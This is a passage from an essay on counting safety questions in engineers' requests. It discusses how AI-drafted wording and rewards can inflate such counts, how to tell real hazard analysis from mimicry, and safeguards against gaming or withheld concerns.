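From the second quarter of 2023, the share of answers containing these words was about 14% above its earlier trend. To check that this wasn't ordinary drift, Liu made 1,000 comparison lists of other words that had been about equally common. The list that rose most was about 7% above its trend.

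Use of the 56 words rose by about 29% relative to the comparison words on the third of sites where people had edited the fewest answers before ChatGPT came out, but didn't change on the third where they had edited the most. The difference depended mainly on how often people edited their own answers, and little on how often others edited them.

Careful writers replacing the model's words with their own can't fully explain the pattern, because it was even stronger among answers that nobody had edited. People on sites where revising is common may have used AI less, but Liu had no record of who used a model and couldn't test this.

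The study concerns answers, and people may write questions differently. It still suggests that the same change in vocabulary can mean different things in different groups, and that an average across all groups describes none of them well. For example, a company might find that safety wording had doubled in teams that send an assistant's draft unchanged but stayed level in teams that write their own requests.

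When an AI assistant drafts a request, the engineer who sends it is still responsible for what it says, but the wording is much weaker evidence of what the engineer was thinking. The engineer's instructions to the assistant and any changes to the draft still provide some of that evidence. If an engineer types "get this approved" and the assistant adds three paragraphs about misuse, the concern about misuse came from the assistant, whereas an engineer who types "I'm worried that customers could see each other's files" had the concern before the draft was written. However, a company that saved every instruction and draft would be watching its staff more closely than before, and people who know this may write their instructions for an audience too.

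### Learning a practice by using its words

There is a good case that borrowed wording can be the start of real improvement, even though it has looked like damage so far.

Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen made this case in 2013 about companies that describe themselves as more socially responsible than they are. They call such descriptions "aspirational talk". They argue that stating an ideal can help an organization move towards it, so a gap between words and actions isn't always hypocrisy to eliminate. Employees and critics can quote the words back to managers and ask when the actions will follow.

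The argument is probably stronger for engineers' requests than for corporate publicity, because somebody can reply to a request. Suppose a team copies the phrase "we have considered failure modes" from another team's form into its own request. If a reviewer asks which ones, the team has to find an answer, and next time it may think about failure modes before it fills in the form.

People also need words to notice things. A borrowed list of hazards could give a starting point to the novices Miyake and Norman described, who know too little to form a question. Nuclear workers presumably recite their list of questions before it becomes a habit. In the password experiment by Yardim and colleagues, a single sentence from someone else made developers' code much more secure.

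If this is right, a company that punished every empty use of safety language could stop people from learning. The fall from 77% to 36% also wouldn't prove that the culture had got worse, because the average quality of a practice falls when many beginners take it up, even if everyone is improving.

But words may not lead to actions. The developers who pasted security wording from their instructions into Copilot still produced flawed programs. Aspirational talk seems most likely to help when somebody compares it with what people do. If reviewers approve a request as soon as they see the right phrase, they never ask the question that would have taught the team something.

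### Telling learning from mimicry

Naming specific hazards is one sign of learning. An engineer who asks, "This model reads customers' emails, so could a stranger send one that makes it forward the others?" gives better evidence of learning than one who says "We take misuse seriously", which would fit any product. The question does this without using the words "safety" or "misuse". An AI assistant can now list specific hazards in seconds, so specificity is weaker evidence than it used to be. A reviewer could ask the engineer, in conversation, which hazard on the list worries them most and why.

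The timing of safety questions is harder to imitate than their wording. A team that is learning should start asking before it settles the design, while a team that only wants approval can wait until the form is due. To check this, the company has to record when teams make each important decision, because a question asked two months before launch may still come after the design is fixed. Teams that knew reviewers rewarded early questions could send an empty one early, but they would then have to deal with the reply.

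The best evidence that a safety question was sincere is probably a plan that changes after the answer. Delaying a launch, removing a feature or adding a test burdens a team, so few teams would do it just for show. A company could sample 50 answered questions each quarter and check whether the team did anything differently. The share of questions that lead to changes should never be 100%, because many plans need no change, and it may fall as a team learns to design well. Reviewers may also demand trivial changes if their managers start counting them.

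In the invented example, a company could measure whether real analysis was growing along with the words. It would draw a random sample of requests with safety wording and ask each team to show its analysis. Multiplying the share of requests with safety wording by the share of those with a real analysis gives the proportion of all requests that have both:

- Before the reward, 31% × 77% = 24%.
- After it, with mimicry alone, 66% × 36% = 24%.
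- After it, if half of the worded requests have a real analysis, 66% × 50% = 33%.

In the last case, the wording is a less reliable sign than before, since it is right only 50% of the time. But 33% is more than the 30% of requests that had any analysis before, with or without the wording, so some teams must have started to analyze hazards. With a sample of 100 requests, the 50% would be uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the company would need a larger sample, or several quarters of data, to be confident.

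### Safeguards

The obvious precaution is to avoid rewarding or ranking anyone by their safety questions. Campbell similarly urged researchers to evaluate policies and refuse to evaluate individuals, partly because people whose careers are at stake can sabotage the measurement. A company could use its log to check whether a new training course worked, but never use it to decide who gets a bonus.

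This removes only the deliberate rewards. Approval is also a reward, and a review team can't stop giving it. Engineers will also guess what managers want, even if nobody says so. And a measure with no consequences is easy to ignore, as at BP's Texas City refinery, where nobody's bonus depended on the worsening count of leaks. Managers can avoid that by promising to investigate large changes in the log and making clear that an investigation won't count against the team.

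The most useful safeguard is to have people read a random sample of requests and check whether the safety wording is still backed by analysis. Readers should look for the analysis itself and ignore how well the team describes it. At 20 minutes per request, one person could read 100 requests in about a week. The readers should come from outside the teams that write the requests, and preferably from outside the review team, which may have encouraged the wording. In one of Campbell's examples, a school program in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' gains in test scores, and an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to the test.

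A company could also change its codes, the rules for what counts as a safety question, so that people can't learn which words to use. But if the codes change every quarter, a rise or fall in safety questions may come from the new codes. The company can avoid this by keeping the original text of old questions and applying the new codes to them too. Secret codes have other drawbacks. Staff who discover them may feel spied on, and outsiders can't check them, which was also a problem with the search terms behind Google Flu Trends. A reasonable compromise would be to publish each set of codes once the company has stopped using it.

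If analysts see only a code in place of each person's name, an engineer can't gain credit by asking impressive questions or lose it by asking naive ones. If each person's code stays the same over time, analysts can still see whether people return after a discouraging answer. Anonymity wouldn't stop teams from padding their requests with safety wording, because reviewers have to know whose product they are approving. In a team of four, colleagues could probably still guess who wrote a question.

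Using several measures should make gaming harder because a team would have to fake all of them, but this seems doubtful if all the measures come from text. An assistant can improve the wording of a question, a risk assessment and a design document at the same time. Campbell and many other evaluators of his time assumed that using several measures would help, though he noted that an earlier critic of performance measures doubted it. Adding a measure that nobody can change by writing, such as the share of planned tests that a model passed, would protect better against gaming than text measures alone.

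### When people stop asking

Counting safety questions can also discourage people from asking them. If executives treat a large number of these questions as a sign of trouble, or if each one brings an auditor to the team, engineers will learn to avoid safety wording.

Suppose that, in the invented example, teams that have analyzed hazards cut their use of safety wording from 80% of requests to 20%, and the other teams cut theirs from 10% to 5%. The number of requests with safety wording falls from 310 to 95. Teams are doing as much analysis as before, but reviewers would have lost most of the requests in which they could see signs of it. In a program like Microsoft's, where staff must report projects that meet certain criteria, a team could also avoid review by describing a project so that it doesn't seem to meet the criteria.

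The people who run the log may also have reasons to keep questions out of it. Some police departments improved their figures by failing to record complaints, or by recording them only after solving the crime. Campbell pointed out that this is hard to check because no independent record of the complaints exists. If managers judge a help desk by its unanswered tickets, its staff could ask engineers to phone before filing a ticket. The log would then show fewer unanswered tickets, and nobody could check later what the engineers had asked by phone.

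Withheld questions are probably more dangerous than padded ones. Padded requests waste reviewers' time, but a reviewer can still ask what the team has done, whereas nobody can follow up a question that an engineer decided not to send. If a company has to choose, it should accept some empty safety language to keep the real questions coming. It should also look beyond the log for withheld concerns, for example by surveying people anonymously about whether they have avoided putting a concern in writing. If many say they have, the company should stop counting by team until it finds out why.
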